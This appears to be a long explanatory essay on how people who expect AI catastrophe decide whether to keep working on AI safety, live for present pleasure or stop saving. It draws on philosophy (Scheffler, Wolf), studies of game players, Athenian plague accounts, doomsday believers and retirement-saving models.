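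Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Say there is a 5% chance of a lucky break during those ten years, such as an unexpected discovery in alignment. If trained researchers are ready for it, they have a 40% chance of turning it into survival, but if most of them have gone home, the few who remain have a 10% chance. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then

0.05 × 0.40 = 2% if people stay, and 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% if they leave.

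Someone more pessimistic might put the chance of a break at 0.5%. Humanity's chance then falls to 0.2% if people stay and 0.05% if they retreat. Retreat still eliminates three-quarters of that chance, but the loss is 0.15 percentage points rather than 1.5. So the argument still holds under considerably more pessimistic assumptions, but each person achieves less by staying.

It also depends on the kind of break. If alignment simply turns out to be easy, humanity may survive whether or not the researchers quit. But the number of people who know the field matters a great deal if the break is a discovery that somebody must develop, test and persuade companies to adopt. Turner imagined a break of this second kind, a theoretical breakthrough with too few people on hand to work out what followed from it.

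Turner also claimed that good plans look much the same whether or not humanity is probably doomed. He borrowed the idea of instrumental convergence, AI researchers' term for the observation that very different goals often call for the same means. Gathering resources, building strength and learning new skills help with almost any ambitious aim. Turner wanted people to set up research organisations, train managers and newcomers, and offer prizes for good ideas. He also wanted them to list the possible miracles by probability and work out what each would require. He advised newcomers to accept that the situation is bleak and that one person is unlikely to save the world, and then, if still interested, to master deep learning.

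This holds best when there is plenty of time. A programme that takes six years to turn students into researchers is worthwhile if catastrophe is ten years away, but nearly useless if it is two years away. Anyone who accepts Christiano's warning about the next three years has to favour work that can help soon. Pessimism about the method matters too. MIRI shifted towards policy because it had become more pessimistic about technical research, so its plan for a probably doomed world was quite different from the one it had followed when it had more hope.

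Turner's case is also much weaker for people who were never working on the problem. If an accountant who expects catastrophe decides to see more of her children, the number of alignment researchers stays the same. Turner did say that retreat would make him feel "like a lazy bum", but he was describing only his own reaction. He also didn't ask anyone to work to exhaustion. He told readers who felt driven by guilt not to push harder, and his picture of the remaining ten years included deep friendships and a good deal of fun.

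### Whether dignity motivates people

Yudkowsky offered dignity as a way to keep people working, but for some readers it had the opposite effect. A popular reply by the commenter AI_WAIFU called it giving up, though it did not dispute Yudkowsky's odds. AI_WAIFU expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future worth having, jokingly described as a "catgirl volcano lair", and, if the world did survive, did not want to remember having aimed for anything less.

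Turner made a similar complaint, using the example of your mother starving inside a professionally secured vault. You are not a burglar, and someone tells you that you probably won't reach her in time, so you should look for dignified plans that would work if the installers had made a mistake, and not get your hopes up about opening the door. Turner thought this would be a terrible way to look, because you are more likely to find a way to get her out if that is what you want, and you can search for one while remembering that you will probably fail.

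He supported this with an older essay in which Yudkowsky himself warned that people who aim only to try their best are too easily satisfied. They seize on the first plan they think of and congratulate themselves on making a full effort. Dignity could have the same weakness. In theory, nobody can earn it without improving humanity's chances, but those chances are very hard to measure, so a person can feel dignified after an afternoon of sincere but useless work.

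The best argument for Yudkowsky's side is also that a plan's chances are hard to measure. Someone at a vault can see whether the door is moving, but two alignment plans may both appear to offer no chance. A commenter under Ladish's reply suggested that people may still be able to sense which plan is more dignified, in which case the feeling helps them choose when their estimates can't. This seems plausible for some choices, such as whether to test a model before releasing it, but it is harder to believe for a choice between two obscure research programmes.

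Ladish reported that a leading alignment researcher had told him Yudkowsky's constant talk of every plan failing had hurt their motivation. Ladish was fairly sure the problem was real but didn't know how large it was. The researcher was complaining about relentless criticism, which is not quite the same as the dignity slogan. And if the criticised plans really were hopeless, it was reasonable to lose some enthusiasm for them.

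Other readers said that the bleakness had spurred them on. One wrote that the post, together with a technical report on alignment, had shown them that nobody knew what to do and convinced them to try to solve the problem themselves. Asked about their plans, they said they had set aside four days that month to think about it. They expected it to remain a hobby, because they lived in Europe and knew of no organisations there doing such work. A second reader decided not to leave the matter to the experts, and was rather happy at the thought of helping to save the world. A third was considering leaving a well-paid job to work on preventing catastrophe, and would "probably go into art or something" only if the chance of success was literally zero.

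These people chose to comment, and someone who had lost interest in AI safety would have had little reason to. They were also saying what they intended to do, within days of reading the post. Rob Bensinger advised people to try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them, and such testimony doesn't seem to support a stronger conclusion. One commenter needed more than one attitude, because they thought the mourning and acceptance they had gone through in 2017 was important but did not want to be in that mood hour by hour while getting work done.

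### Do warnings of doom reduce effort?

To find out whether AI warnings lead people to do less useful work, researchers would have to warn some people and not others, then compare how much work each group did. The available studies of AI warnings measure opinions instead. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a Harvard University event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares's book with Yudkowsky. They matched the before and after answers of 89 participants. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it.

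Afterwards the median estimate was 70%, and 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Their answers don't suggest they had concluded that nothing could be done. But Kestin and Soares asked how likely extinction or severe disempowerment would be if AI development went unimpeded, so someone could answer 70% while expecting governments to step in. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and one of the researchers was a co-author of the book. The researchers asked about risk, confidence and priority, but did not measure effort.

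Experts may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of people who work in AI, participants read short pieces on AI safety. Afterwards, they were slightly less inclined to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned. These shifts were too small to show that the reading had any effect, so the survey doesn't show what experts do once a warning has persuaded them.

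Climate researchers have run much larger tests of what moves people to act. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a "global intervention tournament" in 63 countries. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, which describes the data, reports that 258 researchers collected responses from 59,508 eligible participants between July 2022 and July 2023 to test 11 interventions that experts had proposed. Differences in results are less likely to come from different samples, tasks or times of year when researchers test many messages side by side than when they compare separate studies.

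A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that giving people feedback on their carbon footprints failed to change their behavior, while other approaches did better. Environmental agencies and charities have long encouraged people to calculate their footprints, using a kind of tool that British Petroleum first developed and promoted. The finding suggests that a warning may not lead to action even if it is accurate and widely used. It doesn't show that frightening people backfires, because a carbon footprint isn't a prediction of catastrophe.

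An AI tournament could separate the belief that catastrophe is likely from the belief that nobody can prevent it, which people who expect catastrophe often conflate. One group would read that catastrophe is likely. A second would read the same message with an added claim that nobody can prevent it, a third would read it with a list of useful things to do, and a fourth would read something unrelated. The researchers could then offer everyone a real task, such as writing to a legislator, and check weeks later who was still involved. If only the second group did less than the fourth, the harm would come from fatalism rather than the bad news.

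Even reliable findings from climate research would apply only partly to AI. Climate damage varies in degree, so an effort that falls short of its target still prevents some harm, while an effort that almost prevents extinction may save nobody. Most people can also name something they could do about the climate, but far fewer could do so for AI. The two subjects are most alike where ordinary citizens have to act together, by voting or writing to their representatives. Experiments on the general public are much less useful for predicting whether an alignment researcher who has just lost hope will still be at work next year.

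### A defence of climate pessimism

Some climate writers have gone further than these messages and told readers that it is already too late. The American author Roy Scranton holds that "this civilization is already dead" and that people should learn to live with that. He hopes that cultural "arks" will preserve the memory of what humans knew. Critics have accused writers like him of encouraging paralysis, and the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy has said that, on close inspection, Scranton's position is a meaningless gesture.

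The political theorist Mathias Thaler calls this outlook "eco-miserabilism" and defends part of it. He reads these writers as attacking one kind of hope to make room for another. They reject the belief that new technology will rescue the present way of life, because people who trust in a rescue see no need to change anything. They keep "radical hope", the philosopher Jonathan Lear's term for the conviction that something good will emerge even though nobody can yet picture it. Thaler finds some implications of their view disturbing, but he thinks they are useful as a check on wishful thinking.

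Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a miracle that nobody can foresee has something in common with Thaler's view. Like Thaler, he also thinks comforting beliefs get in the way of whatever might still help.

Scranton's pessimism concerns a civilisation, and he expects that some people could survive its end, open the arks and adapt. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to adapt or remember, so radical hope about AI has to mean hoping that the catastrophe won't happen or will stop short of extinction. Someone who has stopped trying to prevent extinction can't fall back on rebuilding afterwards. Thaler also interpreted books and essays rather than studying their readers. He makes a good case that a person can be extremely pessimistic and still have reasons to act, but he doesn't show how many of Scranton's readers acted.

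## Living for present pleasure because the future looks short

Someone who has stopped trying to prevent AI catastrophe still has to decide what to do with the time that remains, and she may decide to enjoy it. Live-now reasoning, which leads from a short expected future to a life devoted to present pleasure, goes roughly like this:

1. The future is probably short.
2. If the future is short, long projects lose their point.
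3. Pleasure now keeps its value.
4. So the sensible thing to do is to pursue pleasure now.

The argument also assumes that only long projects and present pleasures compete for a person's time, which leaves out friends, family and the promises they have already made.

### What a short future changes

The first premise, that the future is short, is true on some forecasts and false on others. If a 30-year-old woman puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% per decade, her chance of getting through five decades without one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so as far as AI is concerned she will probably live to 80. If she puts the risk at about 50% over the next three years, the premise is much more plausible. But she still has about an even chance of getting through those years unharmed, and she will then have to live with whatever she has done to her health and friendships.

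She does have a good reason to see more of the people she loves. Say she visits her parents for ten days a year and would normally expect them to live another 20 years, which gives her 200 more days with them. If she thinks there is an even chance that everyone will die five years from now, the expected number is

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 200 = 125 days.

If she had planned to visit more often in ten years, when she is less busy, that plan now has only an even chance of happening. So she should probably visit more often now, and she is unlikely to regret it if humanity survives.

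The same forecast gives her no reason to break her promises. If she has agreed to drive a neighbour to hospital on Thursday, he needs the lift whether the world ends in five years or in fifty. The people she owes things to face the same short future, and a child who may have only five more years needs her parents for all of them. Some obligations do weaken because their purpose is distant. A promise to look after a young woodland for the next generation is one example, though it keeps some of its point as long as that generation may exist. A short future also weakens the selfish reasons for keeping promises, since a bad reputation has less time to hurt her, but her neighbour needs treatment regardless of her reputation.

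### If nobody comes after us

The second and third premises are about value. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later included in the book *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked his audience to imagine that they would live a normal lifespan, but that a giant asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. He wanted to find out how much of what people value depends on humanity's future. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die.

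Scheffler thinks most people would be deeply dismayed even though they wouldn't live to see it, and many would lose interest in work they now care about. Cancer research is vulnerable because a cure may be a long way off and its value lies in helping large numbers of people over many years. The same is true of much political activism and of efforts to reform institutions or protect the environment. Scheffler doubts that people would be as keen to have children, but he is less sure about the effect on novels, music and scholarship. Cancer researchers already carry on cheerfully knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure, but the thought that nobody would be left to benefit would discourage them.

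The asteroid also kills everyone you love, and horror at their deaths might explain the whole reaction. Scheffler therefore turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Everyone can live out a natural life, but there will be no next generation. He still expected widespread apathy and despair. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities and see less reason to pursue them.

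Scheffler recognised that people might react this way and be wrong to do so. He imagined a drug that would make people falsely believe that humanity was going to survive. He thought most of us would expect the drug to make our work feel worthwhile again, but not to make it worthwhile. This suggests that we think the value of our work depends on what will actually happen to humanity, though we could be mistaken. Scheffler found it implausible that cancer research would be just as valuable with no future patients, but he was undecided about a historian who loses faith in his planned research on Bulgarian military history.

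Scheffler doubted that people would go on finding the same things pleasant, though he said that projects aimed at comfort and pleasure looked least likely to suffer, which seems to support live-now reasoning. In James's novel, people lose interest even in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it. The main character, an Oxford don, tries to take pleasure in books, music, food and wine, but he rarely feels any and can hardly tell it from pain. The only people who escape the gloom have little imagination or enormous egos. Scheffler thought it at least possible that an excellent meal would be less rewarding to people who knew they were the last humans.

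He was more confident that people would still want relief from severe pain, and that friendship would remain important, although friends might have fewer interests left to share. People would also still care whether humanity survived. Someone who accepts this has a reason to spend time with friends and to work to prevent catastrophe, but she shouldn't count on pleasure to replace everything else.

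James's novel is weak evidence for any of this. The philosopher Avram Hiller points out in *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023) that her characters hoard goods because no younger generation will look after them in old age, and that this is part of why their society breaks down. In the film version, the factions go on fighting even after a child is born. Selfish fear may therefore explain some of what Scheffler attributes to the loss of future people. The philosopher Mark Johnston raises a broader problem with imagined cases in *Death and the Afterlife*, his Boston Review piece on Scheffler's book. He suspects that his predicted reactions differ from his real ones, partly because he wants to see himself in a good light.

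### Wolf's reply

The philosopher Susan Wolf replied to Scheffler in the same volume by discussing Alvy Singer, Woody Allen's character in *Annie Hall*, who at nine refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because the end is billions of years away, but Scheffler thought Alvy might have a point if it were due soon after his own lifetime. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Death and the Afterlife*, Wolf concluded instead that Alvy would still have time to do something useful, as would everyone else. She granted that the news would be disorienting at first, but saw no good reason why people should not eventually "snap out of it" and go on trying to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Trisel (2004) had already disputed the claim that human efforts are pointless if humanity will come to an end.

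An example from the philosopher Travis Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, makes her position easier to accept. A sculptor called Alice is carving a block of ice for an exhibition that lasts one night. The sculpture will melt by dawn, there will be no photographs, and nobody who wasn't there will ever hear of it. While carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still come and enjoy the sculpture exactly as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks Alice would be mistaken to value it less. He admits that reasonable people disagree about this. Scheffler might reply that part of the sculpture's value came from carrying on a tradition, which is now about to die out.

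Timmerman also argues that most people's work is more like Alice's than like cancer research, because it mainly serves people who are already alive. A nurse's patients need her this week, and a bus driver's passengers want to get home tonight. If workers like these have lost anything, they could make up for it by taking up projects that don't need a distant future. He still thinks it would be appropriate to mourn humanity's end, even if nobody's life went worse because of it.

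Live-now reasoning faces a problem whether Wolf or Scheffler is right. On Wolf's view, many projects keep their point, so the second premise is mostly false. On Scheffler's, many projects do lose their point, but many pleasures may too, which casts doubt on the third premise. The argument works best for someone whose projects all depend on a distant future and whose enjoyment doesn't. That may be true of some people, but it is odd to assume it of everyone.

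### When extinction is likely but not certain

Scheffler and Wolf discuss people who know that humanity will end. Someone who gives humanity a 30% chance of survival is in a different position, and some invented numbers show how different. Suppose a historian's book would be worth 10 units if people go on reading history and, on Scheffler's more pessimistic view, 2 units if they soon die out. Its expected value is

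0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 units.

He has lost more than half of what he hoped for and might now prefer another project, but the book is far from worthless. If he agrees with Wolf that it would be worth, say, 9 units even to the last generation, its expected value is 9.3 and he has hardly any reason to stop writing.

A person's feelings may not match her estimate of humanity's chances of survival. Scheffler's conjecture is about confidence, which might collapse well before that estimate gets anywhere near zero. If she then loses interest in her work, that shows how she feels about a future without people. The work may still have a point, because humanity may survive.

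People who are uncertain whether a catastrophe will happen can also try to prevent it, which the characters in the infertile world mostly cannot do. Scheffler concluded that if so much of what we value depends on later generations, we should be more determined to protect them from threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. According to Boston Review, Wolf and a fellow commentator, Harry Frankfurt, noticed that this reason is partly selfish, because each of us would suffer if our own projects stopped mattering to us. A person who cares only about enjoying her own life would therefore have a reason to want humanity to survive for at least a few generations after her.

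The thought experiments fit AI catastrophe imperfectly in two ways. Scheffler let everyone who hears the news live out a normal life, to separate the loss of humanity from the loss of one's own years. If AI kills everyone, people lose both, and a 25-year-old may grieve mainly for the years she herself would lose. She may instead expect humans to survive under the permanent control of machines. Johnston argued that not just any human future would keep our present efforts meaningful, and one of his examples was humanity surviving as docile food for hungry aliens. By his reasoning, whether the historian's book would keep its value under AI control depends on whether anyone could still live a worthwhile life.

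### What players did before their world ended

The makers of online games sometimes do something a little like Scheffler's experiment, which nobody can run in the real world. In December 2011 the Korean company XLGames began its fourth private test of ArcheAge, a fantasy game in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses in a shared world. After about 11 weeks the company deleted that world, including every character and all their property. Kang, Blackburn and colleagues (2017), in *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped*, analysed about 275 million records of what 81,174 players did in the test. The title reverses a saying often attributed to Martin Luther, that he would plant his apple tree even if he knew the world would go to pieces tomorrow.

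The researchers took 22,945 people who had played on at least five days and compared each player's last day with their earlier days. They counted an action as unusual if its frequency was more than two standard deviations from the player's average. About 41% did something unusual on their last day. Those who had stayed until the end tended to stop improving their characters. They gained fewer levels, changed their abilities less, and accepted and completed fewer quests. Kang and colleagues think that players do these things mainly for a later reward, and so stop when there is no time left to enjoy it. This fits the second premise, but only for tasks that people don't much enjoy for their own sake.

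Players who had quit weeks earlier also cut back on levels, abilities and quests on their last day, although the game world was going to continue without them. Leaving the game therefore seems enough to explain most of the change, and we learn little from the study about Scheffler's question of how much it matters to people that everyone else's future is ending too.

The players didn't go on a final spending spree either. Kang and colleagues had expected them to spend more of their game money because it was about to become worthless, but the share they spent had levelled off by the fourth week and may have dropped slightly towards the end, possibly because players who wanted a house or a boat had bought it early enough to enjoy it. Their public chat stayed mildly positive. On the last day, those who had stayed were more likely than usual to exchange messages, trade items and form groups with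 other players, which seems to fit the argument for seeing friends better than the argument for a life of pleasure.

Antisocial acts did rise slightly. ArcheAge punishes players who kill members of their own side, and the researchers called these killings murders. Relative to permitted kills, murders were common in the first weeks, when people were trying out the rules, then became rarer, and began to rise again in the last third of the test. Only 334 of the 81,174 participants (0.4%) committed one in the final two weeks, though the share among those still playing must have been higher because many had left by then. Some of the 334 had been killing throughout, while one group murdered much more often near the end.

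Players who quit early behaved worse than those who stayed. Killing other players ranked sixth among the actions that increased on the quitters' last day, but 48th among those who saw the world end, although the penalties had lost their force for both groups. The researchers suggest that those who stayed felt some loyalty to the game, while the quitters had lost interest in the game and its rules. If that is right, losing attachment to other people may be more dangerous than believing that time is short.

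### The plague at Athens

In 430 BC, during a war with Sparta, plague broke out in Athens. Thucydides, who caught the disease and recovered, wrote in his history of the war that people began to do openly what they had previously done in secret. They had seen rich men die suddenly and poor men inherit their property. Their lives and their money seemed equally unlikely to last, so they spent quickly and looked for pleasure. Few were willing to work for an honourable goal that they might not live to reach. Respect for the gods seemed useless when the pious died along with everyone else, and criminals did not expect to live long enough to stand trial.

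These Athenians followed the argument from its first premise to its last, and then dropped their obligations too. Most of them were wrong about how little time they had. Historians commonly estimate that the plague killed between a quarter and a third of the population, so most people lived to face whatever they had done. Athens kept fighting for about another 25 years. Thucydides also described people who visited sick friends because they would have been ashamed to stay away, and many of these visitors caught the plague and died.

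Thucydides was one witness and gave no figures, so nobody can tell from his account whether one Athenian in ten behaved like this or nine in ten. Nor can anyone tell how much of the disorder came from expecting to die rather than from war, overcrowding and the collapse of the courts. Someone who expects AI catastrophe today also lives among healthy people and working police, unlike an Athenian during the plague.

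Kang and colleagues could count everything the players did, but only in a game. As they acknowledge, no human being died when the company deleted the world. The players returned to ordinary life, and many may have known from three earlier tests what was coming. A game is also what Scheffler called a self-contained bubble of significance, in which people agree for a while to care about things like building a hotel in Monopoly. The end of a game takes away much less than the end of humanity would. The players could also know that the end was coming, whereas nobody can know this about AI, and a person who gives humanity a 30% chance of surviving still has a 30% chance of picking apples from a tree planted now.

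### Two people who expect it

In *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, Mahajan (2025), a student, described trying to live with such a forecast. The essay was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss AI risk. "If there are a few years left, I want to spend them fully", Mahajan wrote, describing long hours with friends, frequent treats, and working until it was impossible to string a sentence together. Mahajan had stopped going to lectures but spent most of that time in a research building, and also reported lonely days and a good deal of wasted time.

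Mahajan accepted the first premise but not the rest of the argument. The essay describes pleasure and hard work as two ways of using the same few years. Another passage is closer to fatalism, saying that the student's own effect on the risk would almost certainly "round down to zero". When readers worried about burnout, Mahajan replied that the essay sounded more depressed than intended and that most days were pretty happy.

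Seeking pleasure had not helped everyone who replied. A 21-year-old had tried to escape the future by concentrating on relationships and romance, and reported their most depressing Christmas so far. A 24-year-old software engineer, who no longer believed in planning for their thirties, had settled for working on interesting problems even if AI might soon solve them. For the engineer, work was the thing most worth enjoying now. These are only two people, but they show that some lives can fit poorly into the categories of "long projects" and "present pleasures".

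An older LessWrong writer with a small daughter guessed in 2025 that there was perhaps a 3% to 5% chance of things going well. The writer compares enjoying life now to harvesting, and preparing for the future to sowing. A likely catastrophe favours harvesting in theory, but the writer thinks that in practice the right balance depends mostly on what a person needs to flourish, including sleep, play, friends and meaningful work, and that those needs don't change much with the forecast. People who enjoy nothing now also work less well and may forget what they are trying to save.

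The writer would work harder when effort seemed to be making progress and give more time to hobbies when it didn't. That is close to Yudkowsky's reason for trying a little less hard. But the parent rejected giving up and retiring to the countryside, because that would require more certainty about the end than a 3% or 5% chance provides.

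## Dropping savings, education and other long-term plans

Someone who may not live to be old has a reason to save less for old age. The same goes for any plan that takes effort or money now and brings benefits much later, such as a degree. Some people who expect AI catastrophe drop such plans entirely, though for many of them a smaller adjustment would fit their own forecasts better.

### How much less to save

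Economists often simplify a life to two periods, work and retirement. Suppose a woman earns all her income in the first period and lives on her savings in the second. With probability p, AI kills everyone before the second period starts and her savings are wasted. She cares equally about both periods. Her wellbeing in each is the logarithm of her spending, so doubling her spending adds the same amount of wellbeing whether she starts rich or poor.

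If she saves a share s of her income, her expected wellbeing is

ln(1 − s) + (1 − p) ln(s),

leaving out her income and the interest rate, which don't affect the best choice of s. She should keep saving until the last unit she puts away costs her as much now as she can expect it to give her later. At that point 1/(1 − s) = (1 − p)/s, and therefore

s = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

With no risk of catastrophe, the woman in this example saves half her income, because her retirement will be as long as her working life and she will get no state pension. Hardly anyone saves that much, so a more realistic version gives retirement less weight, and she saves 15% when there is no risk.

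| Chance of catastrophe before retirement | Share saved, equal periods | Share saved by someone who would otherwise save 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 15% |
| 20% | 44% | 12% |
| 50% | 33% | 8% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% |

In both versions she saves less as the risk rises, but she stops only if she is certain of catastrophe. This is partly because the model uses logarithmic utility, which makes having nothing to spend infinitely bad. Real retirees usually have family or a state pension to fall back on, and a person with such support could sensibly stop saving before she was certain.

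*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a simpler rule, which is to multiply your usual savings by the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world profoundly, will not arrive before you retire. If that chance is 50%, the woman who would normally save 15% would save 7.5%, very close to the 8% in the table. The rule reduces savings too much for people who need to save a large part of their income, because the less they have saved, the more each dollar would matter to them in retirement.

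### When the risk comes

Forecasters usually give a chance of catastrophe over several years, while people save and borrow at yearly rates. If a 20% risk over ten years is spread evenly, the risk in each year is

1 − 0.8^(1/10) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2%.

A 50% risk of catastrophe over ten years comes to about 6.7% a year. Each year of delay therefore takes a further 6.7% off what a future payment is worth to someone who expects that risk.

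Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, has not paid into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, for about ten years. He told a podcast that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point" (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Soares is not a fatalist, since he also said that he didn't think catastrophe was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it.

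Two people with the same ten-year forecast can have good reasons to save very different amounts. For example, a 35-year-old who had planned to retire at 65 might put the risk of AI catastrophe over the next decade at 50%. If she thinks every later decade will be just as dangerous, her chance of reaching retirement is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and she should save about 2% of her income instead of 15%. If she thinks humanity will be safe after this decade, her chance is 50% and she should save about 8%.

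Neither of them should stop saving completely unless they have already saved enough. Suppose a woman in the equal-period version earns 100 units and already has 50 saved. With no risk of catastrophe, she would want half of the total, 75, for the second period, so she would save another 25. With a 50% risk, she would want only a third of the total, 50, which she already has, so she can spend everything she earns from now on. Soares kept the account he opened at Google, and whether his decision fits his forecast depends on what else he owns.

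People who stop saving for retirement will have less to live on if catastrophe comes later than they expect. Someone who had saved $10,000 a year for the past ten years and earned 7% on it would now have about $138,000. Tiarsmith (2026), in *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement*, adds that people who stop contributing also give up any matching payments from their employer. If the employer matches each dollar, a worker who contributes one dollar gets two in her account, so even with a 50% chance of catastrophe, the expected value of her contribution is one dollar before interest. People who guess wrong may have to live on Social Security, the American state pension, which pays the average retiree $2,095 a month.

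### Losing your life or losing your job

"I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy," Soares said on the podcast. "I'm an AI kills all humans guy." A person can fear both, but expecting to die early is a reason to save less for later, while expecting to lose her wages is a reason to save more.

In the equal-period model with a 30% risk of catastrophe, a worker who earns 100 now and expects to earn another 60 in the second period needs to save only about 6. If she becomes convinced that AI will take her later job, she should save about 41, because she will have to live entirely on savings in the second period. If she thinks there is an even chance of losing her later wages in a world without catastrophe, she should save about 32. She saves that much even though she may not need the money, because having nothing would be much worse than having a little too much.

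AI might also make everyone so rich that private savings hardly matter. Elon Musk, who has often predicted abundance, has questioned long-term retirement saving too, though InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026) notes that his forecast differs fundamentally from Soares's. In the equal-period model, a person who thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe, a 30% chance of abundance for all and a 40% chance of needing her own money should save about 29%, compared with 41% if she ignored the possibility of abundance. The lower figure applies only if she believes the wealth will reach her. Someone who expects machines to do all the work and their owners to keep the proceeds should save more.

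One weakness of the Effective Altruism Forum rule is that it treats savings as useless in every future with transformative AI, including those in which the saver is alive but has no job. One commenter on the draft planned to guard against automation by investing in companies developing advanced AI, whose shares might rise as wages fall.

Press accounts often group these different expectations under one headline. 虎嗅网's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), which introduces a Chinese translation of a Business Insider feature by Rob Price, describes AI workers in Silicon Valley who have stopped saving or plan to spend their retirement money within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had less money each year. Another person found it hard to imagine leaving money untouched until 60 because the world would be so different by then. Expecting a very different world doesn't necessarily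 mean fearing death, and people might badly need the money in such a world.

A researcher whom the article calls Henry thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would threaten all of humanity within a few years. He had given up dating to concentrate on preventing this, gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits, and was building a shelter against engineered diseases for less than $10,000, including three years of food. A data scientist advised clever people to become attractive, because she expected machines to make intelligence less valuable. The introduction also repeats a story about young AI researchers who, unlike Soares, are counting on a long future, and have taken up smoking because they think AI will soon cure cancer.

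### What Harold Camping's followers chose

Journalists went looking for these people, so we can't tell from the articles how common their behavior is. Economists have done more systematic research on how people handle money when they expect to die from other causes.

Harold Camping, president of the Christian network Family Radio, taught that God would take the saved to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on Earth for five months, until God destroyed all creation. Either way, nobody would have any use for money after 21 May. In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) recognised that the prediction could therefore be used to measure how firmly people believed him.

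In the two weeks before the date, the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and another at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also think Christ will return soon, but they hold that nobody can know when. Participants saw 50 sums between $1 and $500 and circled each one they would rather receive in four weeks than get $5 immediately. A coin toss decided whether their choices would count. If they did, the researchers drew one of the sums at random. Participants who had circled it would be paid that sum in four weeks, and the others would get $5 that day. Nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

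Nearly all of the 23 followers in the analysis preferred $5 now to any later sum they were offered. Only one would have accepted less than $500, and that person wanted $200. Among the 29 Adventists, the median was $7. A perfectly patient person who saw a 50% chance that the world would end would ask for $10, and one who saw an 80% chance would ask for $25. Augenblick and colleagues estimated ordinary impatience from the Adventists' answers and, after allowing for it, calculated that the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure the world would end.

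The followers' choices made sense given that belief, but the forecast was wrong. Several told the researchers that they were making similar decisions outside the experiment, and newspapers reported believers emptying their bank accounts or closing their businesses. Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 50% over ten years can't justify doing the same, because by her own estimate she has an even chance of needing the money.

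The samples were small, and about half the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some of them thought taking part looked like gambling or work on the Sabbath, so the strictest believers may be missing. The researchers couldn't offer more than $500, so we don't know what the followers would have done with $5 million at stake. *The economics of faith*, the version published in 2016, also concludes that these beliefs were extreme and sincere.

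The researchers also read the 1,538 messages posted on a forum about the prophecy in the month before and the month after the date. Two hours after the predicted time, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting that Camping had meant midnight in Jerusalem. When that passed too, somebody pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. The group kept proposing new dates until 23 May, when Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. AI forecasts rarely give an exact date, so it is even harder to tell when one has failed. Somebody who plans to start saving again once the danger has passed may never be sure that it has.

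### Expecting to die, and expecting a war

Most people who misjudge how long they will live are wrong by much less than Camping's followers were. *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) surveyed about 4,500 people about their chances of surviving. Compared with official mortality tables, the young were too pessimistic and the old were too optimistic. Young people gave a lot of weight to rare, dramatic causes of death such as plane crashes. In a model of lifetime saving, the average person with these beliefs reached retirement with about 26% less saved than someone who used the official figures.

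That 26% comes from a simulation rather than observed savings. It also depends heavily on how the researchers set up the model, since an earlier draft by Heimer and colleagues put the shortfall at 10%. The survey answers are more direct evidence. In the draft, the researchers compared people who were unusually pessimistic about their survival with people who were unusually optimistic (two standard deviations below and above the average). The pessimists had about a 13% chance of spending more than they earned, compared with 5% for the optimists, and a 33% chance of saving around a tenth of their income, compared with 50%. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for income, education and financial knowledge.

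They were still cautious about saying that pessimism causes people to save less, and thought it would be unethical to test this by changing people's beliefs about death. Half the respondents saw the official survival figures, but this made little difference to what they believed about their own lifespans. Similarly, people may not adjust their savings in proportion to a new AI forecast.

A personal risk of death also affects saving differently from a risk that everyone will die. A father who expects to die young may save more so that his children will have something to live on, but in an AI catastrophe the children die too. A parent who saves mainly for his children should therefore cut back more in response to AI risk than to an equal risk of dying from illness.

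Nuclear war is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe, because it could kill a saver's heirs as well. Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, compared private saving in the United States after the Second World War with the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* show how close they think the world is to nuclear conflict. He also tried a measure based on press coverage. Americans saved less when the threat seemed greater, and the effect was large. Slemrod did not regard these tests as conclusive. Many other things change in an economy over several decades, and some might happen to move with the clock.

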